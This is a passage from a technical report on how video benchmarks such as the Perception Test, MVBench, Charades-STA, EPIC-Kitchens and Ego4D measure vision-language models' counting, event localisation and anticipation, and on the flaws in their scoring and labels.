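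The winner's overall score equals the human average from 2023, although the samples differ because the people saw only three-option questions and one video for each. On the original questions, the best systems are now about level with untrained people.

By 2025, memory was no longer the main difficulty. Heyward and colleagues attribute this to current models keeping all the frames they receive available while answering, so they can look up an earlier event instead of having to remember it. By 2026, according to Kitashov and colleagues, the winner answered 66 of 141 distinct questions correctly more than 95% of the time. Eight of its ten hardest questions were about physics, such as judging the temperature of poured water or working out what would happen if an object moved faster or met less friction. The organisers conclude that the remaining errors no longer come from recall or counting.

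### Counting when the events are fast or many

The Perception Test overstates how well models count, because a rough count can be enough to pick the right answer. If the options are 2, 9 and 4, a model that estimates about four launches will be right. The events are also fairly few and slow. Someone who shows seven objects to the camera in a 23-second video shows one about every three seconds.

*The Low Frequency Trap*, published in August 2026, tests models without these advantages. Its 2,190 animated videos are each 24 seconds long and contain between 0 and 12 events, at rates from one every two seconds to four per second. In one set a ball hits a wall, in another an object blinks, and in a third a diagram changes from one state to another. The model must give the exact number of events. The researchers call a model reliable at a given count and rate if it is right on at least eight of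 ten videos at that count and at every smaller one.

Gemini 3.6 Flash received one frame per second. It was reliable up to 12 changes of state when they came no faster than one per second. Each new state stays on screen until the next change, so a frame taken at any point in between shows it. The model was reliable up to ten hits of the ball, but only at the slowest rate, and it wasn't reliable for even a single blink at any rate. Its overall accuracy was 37.1% on changes of state, 19.6% on the ball and 6.4% on blinks.

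Some of these failures only show that one frame per second is too few. With five or more events at 2.5 per second or faster, the model was right 0.2% of the time, but no system could have counted the events from the frames it received. The researchers therefore repeated the ball task with more frames, and accuracy rose to 29.3% at four frames per second. But in 28.3% of the trials, the model gave the right total with a list of event times that mostly did not match the real ones. Some of this mismatch may come from converting frames into seconds, but a right total is weak evidence that the model found the events.

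In the version that gave the model the most help, it received only three frames around each hit. Accuracy rose to 68.6% and was almost perfect up to five hits, then fell to 57% at eight and to nearly zero at ten or more. The model could have counted the frames and divided by three, so a lack of visual evidence can't explain the failures at high counts. For changes of state, the same method had opposite effects on two models. Gemini fell from 36.8% to 6.3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 26.6% to 69.4%. The researchers suggest that Gemini needed the frames in between to see that a state had persisted.

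Accuracy also drops in real videos as the number of repetitions rises. In a test on about 150 exercise clips, most of Gemini's correct answers were for clips with fewer than four repetitions. For *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) cut more than 32,000 clips from the same source of exercise videos, each with an exact number of repetitions from 1 to 20, and tested seven open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL's count was within one of the correct number for 62.9% of clips with one to six repetitions, but for only 4.9% of clips with 14 to 20. ESCounts, a system built only for counting, reached 65.6% in the higher range.

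Most of the models received 16 frames per clip, which is less than one frame per repetition when there are 20. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal gave models eight frames for every repetition, Qwen3-VL's average error still grew from 2.9 at five repetitions to 7.9 at 20. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the count from the numbers in the model's final layer. Its estimates were much more accurate than the model's own answers, which clustered around a few numbers. The probe worked on artificial clips that all last four seconds, so it could not have relied on clip length. Its accuracy shows that the final layer contains information about the count, but not that the model uses it.

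*Counting Events, Not Seeing Them* (Qian, 2026) looked at an earlier stage, the visual input that reaches the language model, and found evidence of individual events but little of their total. A probe could tell whether an object was on screen in a given two-second window 93.3% of the time. For the total number of appearances, it did slightly better than a formula based only on clip length (72.3% against 67%).

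Qian then gave the model a written timeline with one symbol for each half-second, marking the object as present, absent or in transition. Together with training on the start and end times of each appearance, this raised accuracy on 60 synthetic clips from 51.7% to 65.0%, a gain of eight clips. On 18 real videos, where the answer was one of three numbers, a version trained to read the timelines scored between 72% and 94% when the timelines were correct. With timelines that software produced from the video, it scored 61.1%, no better than with the symbols in random order. Models also did much better on STAR when researchers gave them a correct written record of events.

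## MVBench: existing video datasets recast as short subtasks

MVBench combines questions from STAR, the Perception Test and nine other public datasets into one multiple-choice test. It has 20 subtasks with 200 questions each. Developers have used it as a standard video test since 2023, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* includes it in its results table. The overall score averages very different skills. Seven of the subtasks concern when something happened, what comes next, or how events and states follow one another.

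### From 11 datasets to 4,000 questions

In *MVBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned nine kinds of question from earlier tests on photographs into questions about change. For example, "Is the man on the stage?" became "What direction is the man moving?" They wanted 20 subtasks that nobody could solve from a single frame.

The team then looked for datasets whose annotations already contained the answers. They removed very short clips, in which little moves, and very long ones, so most of the remaining clips last between 5 and 35 seconds. In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) found that the median length is 13 seconds and that 11.3% of the videos are shorter than 5 seconds.

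MVBench copied the multiple-choice questions that STAR and the Perception Test already had. For most of the other datasets, ChatGPT wrote the questions and the team built the options from the annotations. Every question has three to five options in random order. A language model evened out the lengths of the options, because the longest option in such tests is often the correct one.

Many models in 2023 replied with an explanation instead of the letter of an option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the start of each reply, ending in an open bracket, so the model had to continue with a letter. This raised the score of VideoChat, an early video model, from 22.8% to 35.5%, so the answer format could account for a large part of a low score.

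| Subtask | Source | Sample question | Options | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Sequence | STAR | What happened after the person took the food? | Took the box; ate the medicine; tidied up the blanket; put down the cup | 25% |
| Action Prediction | STAR | What will the person do next? | Open the door; take the book; put down the pillow; open the closet | 25% |
| Action Localization | Charades-STA | During which part of the video does the action … occur? | Beginning; middle; end; throughout | 25% |
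| Object Shuffle | Perception Test | Where is the hidden object at the end of the game …? | Under the first, second or third object from the left | 33.3% |
| Action Count | Perception Test | How many times did the person launch objects …? | 3; 2; 4 | 33.3% |
| State Change | Perception Test | Is the lighting device on at any point? | Yes; no; I don't know | 33.3% |
| Character Order | Perception Test | What letter did the person write first on the paper? | l; v; e | 33.3% |

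### What the conversion loses

Action Localization loses the most temporal detail. Its source, Charades-STA, gives the start and end times of actions in home videos, but MVBench reduces these times to four rough answers. If a person sits on a couch from second 12 to second 19 of a 30-second video, "In the middle" is correct whether a model places the action between seconds 10 and 21 or between seconds 14 and 15. Scored by temporal overlap (intersection over union), the first prediction would get 64% and the second 14%.

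The team also chose actions that are easy to find. The videos last more than 15 seconds, and an action at the beginning, middle or end lasts five to eight seconds. If a model receives 16 frames from a 30-second video, at least two of them show the action, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from missing frames. The subtask has one advantage over STAR in that its four options are nearly always the same, so they reveal little about the correct answer.

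For the STAR questions, Li and colleagues randomly moved the start or end of the clips to make events harder to find. This partly removes the shortcut that STAR's original clip boundaries may offer. In Action Prediction, a later end might show the action that the model is supposed to predict, and an earlier one might remove the first hint of it. The paper doesn't say how far the team moved the boundaries or whether it treated prediction clips differently.

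MVBench uses the Perception Test questions unchanged, but some of them require less temporal reasoning than their subtask names suggest. Li and colleagues define State Change as deciding whether an object's state changes during the video, yet a single bright frame is enough to answer "yes" to the sample question about the lamp. The last frame can be enough for Character Order, as it can for the Perception Test's question about reversed letters.

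Object Shuffle is the cups game, so a model still has to follow every swap when the cups are identical. Action Count can be harder than the Perception Test example with the options 2, 9 and 4, because choosing between 2, 3 and 4 requires an exact count.

With 200 questions in each subtask, a score between 50% and 75% has a 95% margin of error of six to seven percentage points. Li and colleagues report no human score for the finished test, so the highest score a careful viewer could reach is unknown.

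### The scores of 2023

Alongside the benchmark, the team built its own model, VideoChat2, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4V, giving both models 16 frames per video. The team also tested a version of VideoChat2 on blank videos.

| Subtask | Chance | VideoChat2, blank video | VideoChat2 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Sequence | 25.0% | 24.5% | 66.0% | 55.5% |
| Action Prediction | 25.0% | 27.0% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
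| Action Localization | 25.0% | 27.0% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Object Shuffle | 33.3% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 29.5% |
| Action Count | 33.3% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| State Change | 33.3% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| Character Order | 33.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% | 52.0% |

Seeing the video helped VideoChat2 a great deal on the two STAR subtasks. On the other five, its score stayed within four points of the blank-video score. The comparison is inexact because the blank-video version also lacked one part of the training, but a model that used the video well would have been much further ahead. Li and colleagues suggest that VideoChat2 had seen too few training examples of localisation and counting.

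If the other State Change questions have the same form as the sample, guessing between "yes" and "no" gives about 50%. This could explain why the score without a video, 46.5%, is above the chance level of 33.3%.

VideoChat2 beat GPT-4V on the overall average, by 51.1% to 43.5%, but on the seven subtasks in the table GPT-4V averaged 46.4% and VideoChat2 42.6%. Most of GPT-4V's overall deficit came from questions based on CLEVRER, a collection of simulated videos in which simple objects move and collide. GPT-4V scored 12.0% on the direction in which an object moves and 11.0% on what would happen if an object were removed. Both scores are less than half the chance level, so it was not simply guessing. It may have declined to answer or repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

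A later version of VideoChat2, with a different language model and additional training data, scored 60.4% overall and 44.0% on Action Localization. It scored 37.0% on Action Count, still no better than the first version did when given no video.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

VideoChat2 was trained on about two million examples from 34 datasets, some of which also supplied material for MVBench. The clearest case is CLEVRER, whose videos are used in five subtasks, a quarter of the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the training questions resemble those in two of these subtasks, Moving Attribute and Counterfactual Inference. Another subtask, Action Antonym, uses videos from Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of hand movements that was also in the training data.

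The team retrained the model without each of these datasets in turn. The average fell from 51.1% to 49.3% without CLEVRER and to 51.0% without Something-Something V2.

The 1.8-point loss is an average over 20 subtasks, so it could reflect much larger losses on a few of them. If the whole loss fell on the two subtasks with similar questions, each would have dropped by 18 points. If it was spread evenly over all five that use CLEVRER, each would have dropped by about seven. Li and colleagues give only the average, so the effect on any one subtask is unknown.

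The team's listed training sources don't include STAR, Charades-STA or the Perception Test, so this overlap doesn't explain VideoChat2's scores on the seven subtasks above. Later models may have trained on any of the 11 source datasets, since all are public, and outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes its training data.

### Scores since 2025

Shin and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 18 of the 20 subtasks, again with 16 frames per video. The models' scores on the seven subtasks were as follows.

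| Subtask | Chance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Sequence | 25.0% | 67.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| Action Prediction | 25.0% | 58.0% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| Action Localization | 25.0% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| Object Shuffle | 33.3% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 38.5% |
| Action Count | 33.3% | 46.5% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| State Change | 33.3% | 54.5% | 72.5% | 58.0% |
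| Character Order | 33.3% | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Average of 18 subtasks | – | 62.9% | 67.4% | 71.6% |

The two STAR subtasks still separate these models, with Qwen3-VL ahead of Qwen2.5-VL by 16 points on Action Sequence and 19.5 on Action Prediction. Qwen3-VL had been behind on STAR's own sequence questions, and the reversal supports the suspicion that the set-up of that earlier comparison suited it badly. Action Prediction also depends on the video more than the rest of MVBench does. It is the only subtask on which all three models in *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) stayed near chance when shown a black screen.

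Character Order scores have doubled since VideoChat2, but the three models are within four points of each other, and some of the gain may come from reading letters better. State Change separates Qwen3-VL from the other two. Qwen2.5-VL's 54.5% is hardly better than guessing between "yes" and "no".

Scores on the remaining three subtasks have barely changed. On Action Localization, two of the models are level with GPT-4V's 2023 score. On Object Shuffle, all three models are within four points of the 40.0% that VideoChat2 scored without a video, and on Action Count they are within six points of its 41.5%.

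Too few frames may explain part of this. Perception Test videos last 23 seconds on average, so 16 frames are about 1.4 seconds apart, which is long enough for a person to swap two cups between frames. Larger models did well on such questions in the 2026 Perception Test competition.

How researchers run the test can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VideoVera*, also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MVBench. Their overall score, 68.7%, is close to Shin and colleagues' 67.4%, and their scores on Action Sequence, Action Prediction, State Change and Character Order are all within five points. On Action Localization, however, they measured 57.0% instead of 41.0%, a difference of 32 correct answers. The questions are the same, so this difference must come from the set-up. One possible cause is how clearly the input indicates where each frame falls in the video,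 because "beginning" and "end" have no meaning without the video's length.

### How well the average separates models

*Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* (Zanella, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) reports average MVBench scores for four open-weight models at two frames per second. InternVL3.5-8B scored 72.9%, Qwen3.5-9B 67.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B 67.1% and Gemma-4-12B 56.9%. With 4,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the 0.6-point gap between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL, the model it replaced, could be noise.

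Gemma scores clearly below the other models on MVBench, but the gap may have little to do with temporal understanding. Gemma is 16 points behind InternVL3.5 on MVBench but 1.4 points ahead of it on TempCompass, which also tests temporal understanding.

The average also changes little with the number of frames. When Zanella and colleagues gave the models only six frames per video, chosen to represent its content, Qwen3-VL's score fell by 2.6 points and InternVL3.5's by 3.0, while Gemma's did not fall. Doubling the rate to four frames per second raised Qwen3-VL's score by 0.8 points.

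Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2023. VideoChat2 scored 50.6% with 8 frames and 51.0% with 64, and a higher resolution lowered its score to 49.9%. They concluded that MVBench mainly tests temporal understanding, but a gain of 0.4 points from eight times as many frames is weak support for that. The result fits better with a test in which a few frames are enough to answer most of the questions that the models get right, and the models fail questions that need many frames, such as the cups game, however many they are given.

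A model can get better at ordering events with almost no change in its MVBench average. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 27,000 questions, some of them about the order of actions in first-person kitchen videos, and rewarded it for correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers. On the team's own test, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 68.8% at putting four actions in order, and from 58.4% to 77.6% at naming the action just before or after another. Its MVBench average went from 68.7% to 68.8%.

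The second of those kitchen tasks closely resembles Action Sequence, on which the same model scored 80.5% before the training. The 22-point gap may come partly from the answer format, since the kitchen test also requires the model to write out its steps in a fixed form. The kitchen actions are also close together, with each pair falling within eight seconds.

MVBench also keeps STAR's wrong options, so a model that cannot tell the order of events can still score about 50% on Action Sequence. If guessing scores about 50%, InternVL2.5's 83.0% means it answered about 66% of the questions without guessing, whether from the order of events or from common sense.

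## Localisation and anticipation scored against an annotated timeline

MVBench reduces the start and end times in Charades-STA to four rough answers to choose from. Charades-STA itself asks for the times, so a model cannot rely on picking the most plausible option. Software compares the model's answer with the annotated span. Benchmarks such as EPIC-Kitchens and Ego4D test anticipation by hiding the later part of a labelled video and comparing the model's forecast with the actions annotators marked there.

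### Temporal overlap

Suppose a person pours milk from second 4 to second 10, and a model answers "6 to 12". The two spans share seconds 6 to 10, which is 4 seconds, and together they cover seconds 4 to 12, which is 8. The temporal overlap, or IoU, is 4/8 = 0.5. For a true span from *s* to *e* and a predicted span from *s′* to *e′*, the formula is

IoU = max(0, min(*e*, *e′*) − max(*s*, *s′*)) / (max(*e*, *e′*) − min(*s*, *s′*)).

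Researchers usually report recall at a threshold, which is the share of questions where the overlap reaches a set value, typically 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The answer "6 to 12" is a hit at 0.5, if an overlap of exactly 0.5 counts, and a miss at 0.7. Many papers also give the mean overlap across all questions.

The same error in seconds lowers the score more when the event is short. An answer of the right length that starts one second late scores 0.78 on an eight-second event and 0.33 on a two-second one. To reach 0.7 on an eight-second event, such an answer can be at most 1.4 seconds early or late.

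Plain overlap gives zero to any answer that misses the event entirely, however close it is. If the true span is 4 to 10, the answers "11 to 17" and "100 to 106" get the same score. For training, *TimeLens2* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a score that depends on distance. When the predicted and true spans are equally long, this score is e^(−*d*/*L*), where *d* is the distance between their starting points and *L* is their length. The first answer then gets e^(−7/6) ≈ 0.31 and the second almost zero. Benchmarks still report plain overlap, so a model that always narrowly misses the event can score the same as one whose answers are far away.

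When an event happens more than once, overlap can give a higher score to an answer that misses one occurrence than to an answer that finds both. If a woman opens the fridge in seconds 2 to 6 and again in seconds 20 to 24, the answer "2 to 6" misses the second opening and scores 4/8 = 0.5. The answer "3 to 9 and 21 to 27" finds both openings, but each span starts and ends late, so it scores 6/14 = 0.43.

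### Charades-STA and its labels

In *TALL*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2017) built Charades-STA from Charades, the collection of home videos that STAR also uses. Charades already had written descriptions of whole videos and start and end times for 157 kinds of activity, but no times for the individual sentences in the descriptions. The team split each description at words such as "then" and "while" and put the subject back at the start of each piece. Software matched keywords in each piece to activity names and gave the piece the matching activity's times. Two of the researchers then checked the results.

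The commonly used test set has 3,720 sentences. *Multi-Modal Interaction Graph Convolutional Network for Temporal Language Localization in Videos* (2021) reports that the videos average 30 seconds and the labelled moments 8 seconds. It lists the scores of CTRL, Gao and colleagues' system, as 23.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 8.9% at 0.7.

Those scores are hardly better than guessing. In a simplified test, every video might last 30 seconds and every moment 8 seconds, with all possible start times equally likely. A program that always answered "11 to 19 seconds" would then be right 24% of the time at the 0.5 threshold and 13% of the time at 0.7. Real moments vary in length and position, so the figure for Charades-STA will differ, but a score in the twenties at 0.5 is weak evidence that a system located the moments.

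The labels have errors too. For *TimeLens*, annotators checked Charades-STA and two other localisation test sets by hand, without seeing the original times. Whoever found an error corrected it, and a second annotator then checked the item. In Charades-STA, 20.6% of the sentences described the same event as another sentence for the same video, so some events count twice, and 34.9% had inaccurate times. Other sentences described something that never happened, happened several times, or was too vague to find.

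The corrected set, Charades-TimeLens, has 3,363 sentences. The annotators rewrote 2,467 of them (73%) and corrected only the times of the other 896, so the set is largely a new test on the same videos. The table shows the share of answers that passed the 0.5 threshold on each version.

| Model | Charades-STA | Charades-TimeLens |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-R1-7B | 71.7% | 30.8% |
| Time-R1-7B | 60.8% | 32.0% |
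| TimeLens-7B | 39.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 42.0% |

The ranking almost reverses on the corrected labels. On the old labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the program that always answers "11 to 19", while two small open-weight models seemed far ahead. *TimeLens* attributes the reversal to the poor quality of the old labels. Some open-weight models probably trained on data with similar labels and learned the labelling patterns, such as how early an action "starts", which would not help them on the corrected set.

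The team also built TimeLens-7B, which does well on the corrected set, so an outside check is useful. On VUE-TR, a localisation test that another group annotated by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean overlap was 41.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 36.0%. Gemini also scored higher than Qwen on the corrected labels, but lower on the old ones. TimeLens-7B came first on VUE-TR with 45.1%.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

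*FinishStrong* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) includes a comparison on the corrected sets. The table combines some of its results on Charades-TimeLens with earlier ones from *TimeLens*.

| Model | Hits at 0.5 | Hits at 0.7 | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.0% | 22.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.4% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 34.0% | 52.8% |
| TimeLens-8B | 63.0% | 35.2% | 55.2% |
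| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.1% | 34.6% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.9% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly better than the models of 2025, but it still misses three events in five at the 0.7 threshold. Progress has been slower than on the Perception Test's multiple-choice questions, where the best systems now match untrained people. On the 9,404 questions in the three corrected sets, Qwen3.8-Max has a mean overlap of 58.1%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 58.2% a year earlier. The best overall result is 61.7%, from FinishStrong-9B, a small model that Zou and colleagues trained specifically for localisation.

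Scores fall further when the test includes very long videos, first-person footage and events that happen several times. Zhu and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks that cover these cases. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged about 30% mean overlap, and 48.0% after further training, mainly on two large collections of localisation examples. Their further-trained version with 4 billion parameters outscored Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger, by 7.5 points on average, so localisation evidently depends more on specific training than on size.

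Localisation scores also depend on how the model is given the time of each frame. *TimeLens* trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL that received the frame times either in one list in the prompt or as text beside each frame. Placing the times beside the frames raised hits at 0.5 by 4.5 points on Charades-TimeLens, where videos average 30 seconds. The gain was 10.8 points on a set with an average length of 135 seconds and 16.4 points on one with an average of 150. A model that recognises an event but matches frames to the wrong times will fail a localisation question, and there are more chances to make that mistake in a long video.

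When the team trained the model to reason in writing before answering, it scored 7.5 points lower on Charades-TimeLens than a version trained to answer directly, and about the same on the set with the longest videos. The reasoning grew shorter during training and mostly described what was visible. The team concludes that localisation depends mainly on perception. This suggests that a high score shows a model can recognise an event and read off its time, but is weaker evidence that it can work out how events relate to each other.

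### Why models place ends worse than starts

Vision-language models write the start time first and then the end time. Zou and colleagues found that the average error on the end was 39% to 65% larger than on the start, even in flagship models. An error in the start time also limits the score. If an event lasts from second 20 to second 40 and the model writes "32" as the start, the best possible overlap is 8/20 = 0.4, which requires an end time of exactly 40.

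To test whether an error in the written start also makes the model's end time less accurate, the team changed only the start. Giving Qwen3.5-9B the correct start reduced its average error on the end from 11.2 to 7.4 seconds, while shifting the start it had chosen raised the error by 27%. The video was the same each time, so a good part of the error came from how the model produces an answer.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because the model is trained on ends only after correct starts, or gets a low reward for a perfect end that follows a bad start. Zou and colleagues first trained their model to give the true end after starts it had generated itself. They then sampled four starts for each question and three ends for each start, and compared each end only with the others that shared its start. This cut the error on the end by 36.5% in tests where they imposed inaccurate starts on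 the model. The 7.4-second error that remained for Qwen3.5-9B after a correct start must have another cause. The end of an action may be harder to locate than the start, or annotators may disagree more about it.

### The Perception Test's action segments

A Charades-STA question specifies the event to find. In the Perception Test's action track, a system has to find every action in a video and label each with one of 63 classes, such as "putting something into something". Annotators marked 73,503 segments in 11,353 videos.

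Contact with objects defines the start and end of a segment. For example, putting sugar in tea starts when the person picks up the spoon and ends when they put it down. If they go on to stir with the same spoon, a new segment begins. The action could also reasonably be said to start when the spoon reaches the cup. Suppose the person picks up the spoon at second 3, reaches the cup at second 5 and puts the spoon down at second 8. A system using that definition would answer "5 to 8" and get an overlap of 3/5 = 0.6, which is a miss at a threshold of 0.7 even though it identified the events correctly.

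The track uses mean average precision (mAP), which also penalises false detections. For each class, the scorer ranks the system's detections from most to least confident. A detection is right if it overlaps enough with a true segment of that class that no higher-ranked detection has matched. At each right detection, the scorer computes precision, the share of detections so far that are right. It then averages these values over all the true segments, with zero for any the system missed. If a video has two door openings and the system's three ranked detections are right, wrong and right, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. If the wrong detection had ranked first, it would be 0.58. The final score averages over all classes and five overlap thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

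Pătrăucean and colleagues trained ActionFormer, a specialised action detector, as a baseline. It scored 15.56 out of 100. It scored 11.4 at a threshold of 0.5 and only 18.8 at the very lenient threshold of 0.1, so most of its errors came from missing or mislabelling actions rather than from imprecise boundaries. It confused rare actions with common ones and pretended actions with real ones. Pretending to iron and ironing, for example, can look the same from one second to the next, and the difference may lie in whether the iron touches the cloth.

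The best entry in the 2024 competition scored 55.0. Heyward and colleagues report that it was also an ActionFormer, but used stronger video and audio networks to describe each moment. In 2025, the organisers required one system to detect both actions and sounds. Heyward and colleagues report that the winner scored 52, the average of the previous year's two separate winning scores. The 2026 competition had no such track, and its coloured-bar questions about pretended actions don't require times as answers. The winners on the original timeline were specialised detectors, so their scores are weak evidence about vision-language models.

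### Asking for an event that is no longer there

A detector can leave out an action it doesn't find, but the usual localisation question to a vision-language model assumes that the event is in the video. *ArrowGEV* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the event is absent by playing videos backwards, so that a person opening a door appears to close it.

For the pilot study, the team first had a language model sort the events in Charades-STA and two other datasets by whether they become a different action in reverse, like opening a door or picking up a glass, or stay the same, like holding a towel or smiling at a laptop. The team labelled 100 events from each dataset by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs on 92% to 96% of them.

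Yu and colleagues then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find the events in the first group in both the original and the reversed videos. For each reversed video, they compared the answer with the mirrored span. If a door opened from second 6 to second 10 of a 30-second clip, the mirrored span is 20 to 24, where the door now closes. A model that can distinguish the direction of events should not place the opening there, so the overlap should be close to zero. But the model's spans overlapped with the mirrored span to a degree that Yu and colleagues call "non-trivial". In their example of a person opening a door, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and other models trained for localisation all marked the closing of the door as the opening.

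The result is less damning than it looks, because the prompt asked for a start and an end time and offered no way to say that the event was absent. A person who had to give a time might also choose the moment when the door moves. Some of the overlap could be luck. The program that always answers "11 to 19" would score equally well on a 30-second video and its reversal, because that interval is centred on the video's midpoint. The pilot shows that the model links "opening a door" with a moving door and answers without noting that the direction is wrong, but not that it is unable to tell the two directions apart when asked.

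Yu and colleagues went on to train the model with a reward for responding to direction. For events that change in reverse, the model earned more if its answer for the reversed video did not match the mirror image of its answer for the original. For events that stay the same, it earned more if the two matched. To measure the effect, they computed

(*F* − *B*) / *F*,

where *F* is the recall on the original videos and *B* is the recall on the mirrored spans in the reversed ones. If a model finds 40% of events in the original videos and returns the mirrored span for 10%, the value is 0.75. It should be near 1 for events that change in reverse and near 0 for those that don't. Training moved the model in the right direction on both groups, and in the door example it now recognised that the event was absent. The reward has a loophole, though, since a model can also earn it by pointing to any other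 part of the reversed video.

Training also raised recall on the original Charades-STA videos from 38.7% to 61.6% at the 0.5 threshold. Most of that gain came from ordinary localisation training, which brought recall to 58.6%. Adding the reward for direction at the end raised it by the remaining 3 percentage points, so learning the direction of events helped only a little with finding them.

### Predicting the next action, or the next twenty

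A localisation question has one right answer, to within about a second, but a question about the future can have several plausible answers, and the annotated timeline records only what happened. STAR allows for this by giving the model four options to choose from, while EPIC-Kitchens and Ego4D let it make several guesses.

EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person videos of people cooking at home. Annotators marked every action with its times, a verb and a noun, such as "pour milk". In the anticipation task, the footage stops one second before an action starts, and the model has to name that action. In the kitchen video from the start of this report, the woman turns on the hob at second 14.5, so the model would see the video up to second 13.5, when she is still pouring. In STAR, by contrast, the model sees the beginning of the clip it is asked about, and sometimes the beginning of the answer.

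The model gives its five best guesses, and it is right if the action that happened is among them. The list can include "turn on hob", "put back milk" and "take spoon", so the model doesn't have to guess which of several sensible steps the person chose. The scorer calculates the share of right answers for each type of action, then averages those shares. Suppose "wash plate" comes up 100 times and the model lists it 90 times, while "peel garlic" comes up twice and the model never lists it. The score is the average of 90% and 0%, or 45%, although the model was right 88% of the time. This keeps a model from scoring well by always listing the five most common kitchen actions.

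In Ego4D's long-term task, a model predicts the next 20 actions in order, each as a verb and a noun. The score is the smallest number of changes that would turn the predicted sequence into the real one, divided by the sequence length. A change can add, remove or replace an action, or swap two neighbours. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). For example, in a shortened sequence of four actions, suppose the real order is take pan, pour milk, turn on hob, stir milk. A model that predicts take pan, turn on hob, pour milk, stir milk needs one swap, so its score is 1/4 = 0.25.

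A model may submit five sequences, and only the best one counts. Five attempts can cover many of the plausible answers when the model predicts one action, but few when it predicts 20. With just two sensible choices at each step, there would be more than a million possible sequences. A poor score can therefore mean that the model made strange predictions or that the person did something else that was equally sensible. Best-of-five scoring also doesn't measure whether the model can identify its most likely forecast.

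Neither benchmark gives credit for predicting a reasonable action that didn't happen, so the scores are useful for ranking systems on the same videos but don't measure how much of the future a model understands.

### Next-event tests of 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have other ways of allowing for several possible futures. *Video-CoE* (2026), a paper on training models to predict events, describes two of them. One of them, AVEP, scores each part of an event separately, so a model that predicts "cut onion" when the person cuts a carrot can still get credit for the verb. One of its measures scores the predicted nouns only in cases where the verb is right.

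FutureBench has four types of question. The simplest asks for the one event that links the scenes shown to a given final event, and harder ones involve longer chains of events. Fixing the ending rules out many otherwise plausible futures. It also changes the skill being tested, because filling a gap between a beginning and an end is easier than predicting what comes next from the beginning alone.

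*FutureOmni* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on forecasting from video, 13 of which could also use the sound. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 64.8% in January 2026, and models did worst on clips with a lot of speech. The forecasts are meant to draw on both the clip and the model's general knowledge. A single accuracy figure can't show how much each contributes, because a model that knows how such scenes usually go could answer many questions without following the clip closely.

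MVBench's Action Prediction questions give some evidence that models use what they saw to choose between the actions that usually come next, since models did little better than chance when shown a black screen instead of the video. But each question has four options, and the video may help mainly by showing which options fit the scene.

*Predict, Then Retrieve* (2026) removes the answer options and separates seeing from forecasting. A model gets the first part of a video and has to find an object's later state, such as chopped or cooked, in a large collection of states. In one control, a language model got only the question. In another, it also got a correct written list of the states so far, with their times, and wrote a short phrase for the next state. Software then looked up the entries closest to that phrase. The right state was among the first five only 6.5% of the time, barely more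 often than with the question alone.

Even a correct record of the past hardly helped. On STAR, correct records raised scores by more than 20 points, but a record of the whole clip often contains the answer to a question about order, whereas the record here stops before the answer. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might get more from the same record. The five attempts also give the model less chance of a match than those in EPIC-Kitchens, because they are the five entries closest to a single predicted phrase. If the model predicts "chopped onion", all five may be versions of chopped onion, and it gets no credit when the cook fries the onion whole.

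## Control experiments: no video, one frame, shuffled frames

In *Predict, Then Retrieve*, a language model given a correct record of the past did hardly better than one given only the question. In control experiments like this, researchers remove part of the video, ask the model the same questions again and measure how much accuracy remains. Three controls are common in benchmarks about time: no video, one frame, and all the frames in random order.

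### What each control removes

In the no-video control, the model gets the question and options either alone or with a video of black frames. This blind baseline measures how well the model can do using wording, common sense and guessing. The single-frame baseline adds one frame, which shows the people, objects and setting but no change. Shuffling keeps every frame and changes only their order.

Two differences summarise the results:

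multi-frame gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with one frame

order gain = accuracy with the frames in order − accuracy with the same frames shuffled

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions of each kind below about videos in which a woman takes several things out of a fridge, one at a time. The scores are invented.

| Question | One frame | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | Multi-frame gain | Order gain |
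|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many different things did she take out? | 35% | 75% | 74% | 40 points | 1 point |
| What did she take out first? | 35% | 75% | 38% | 40 points | 37 points |

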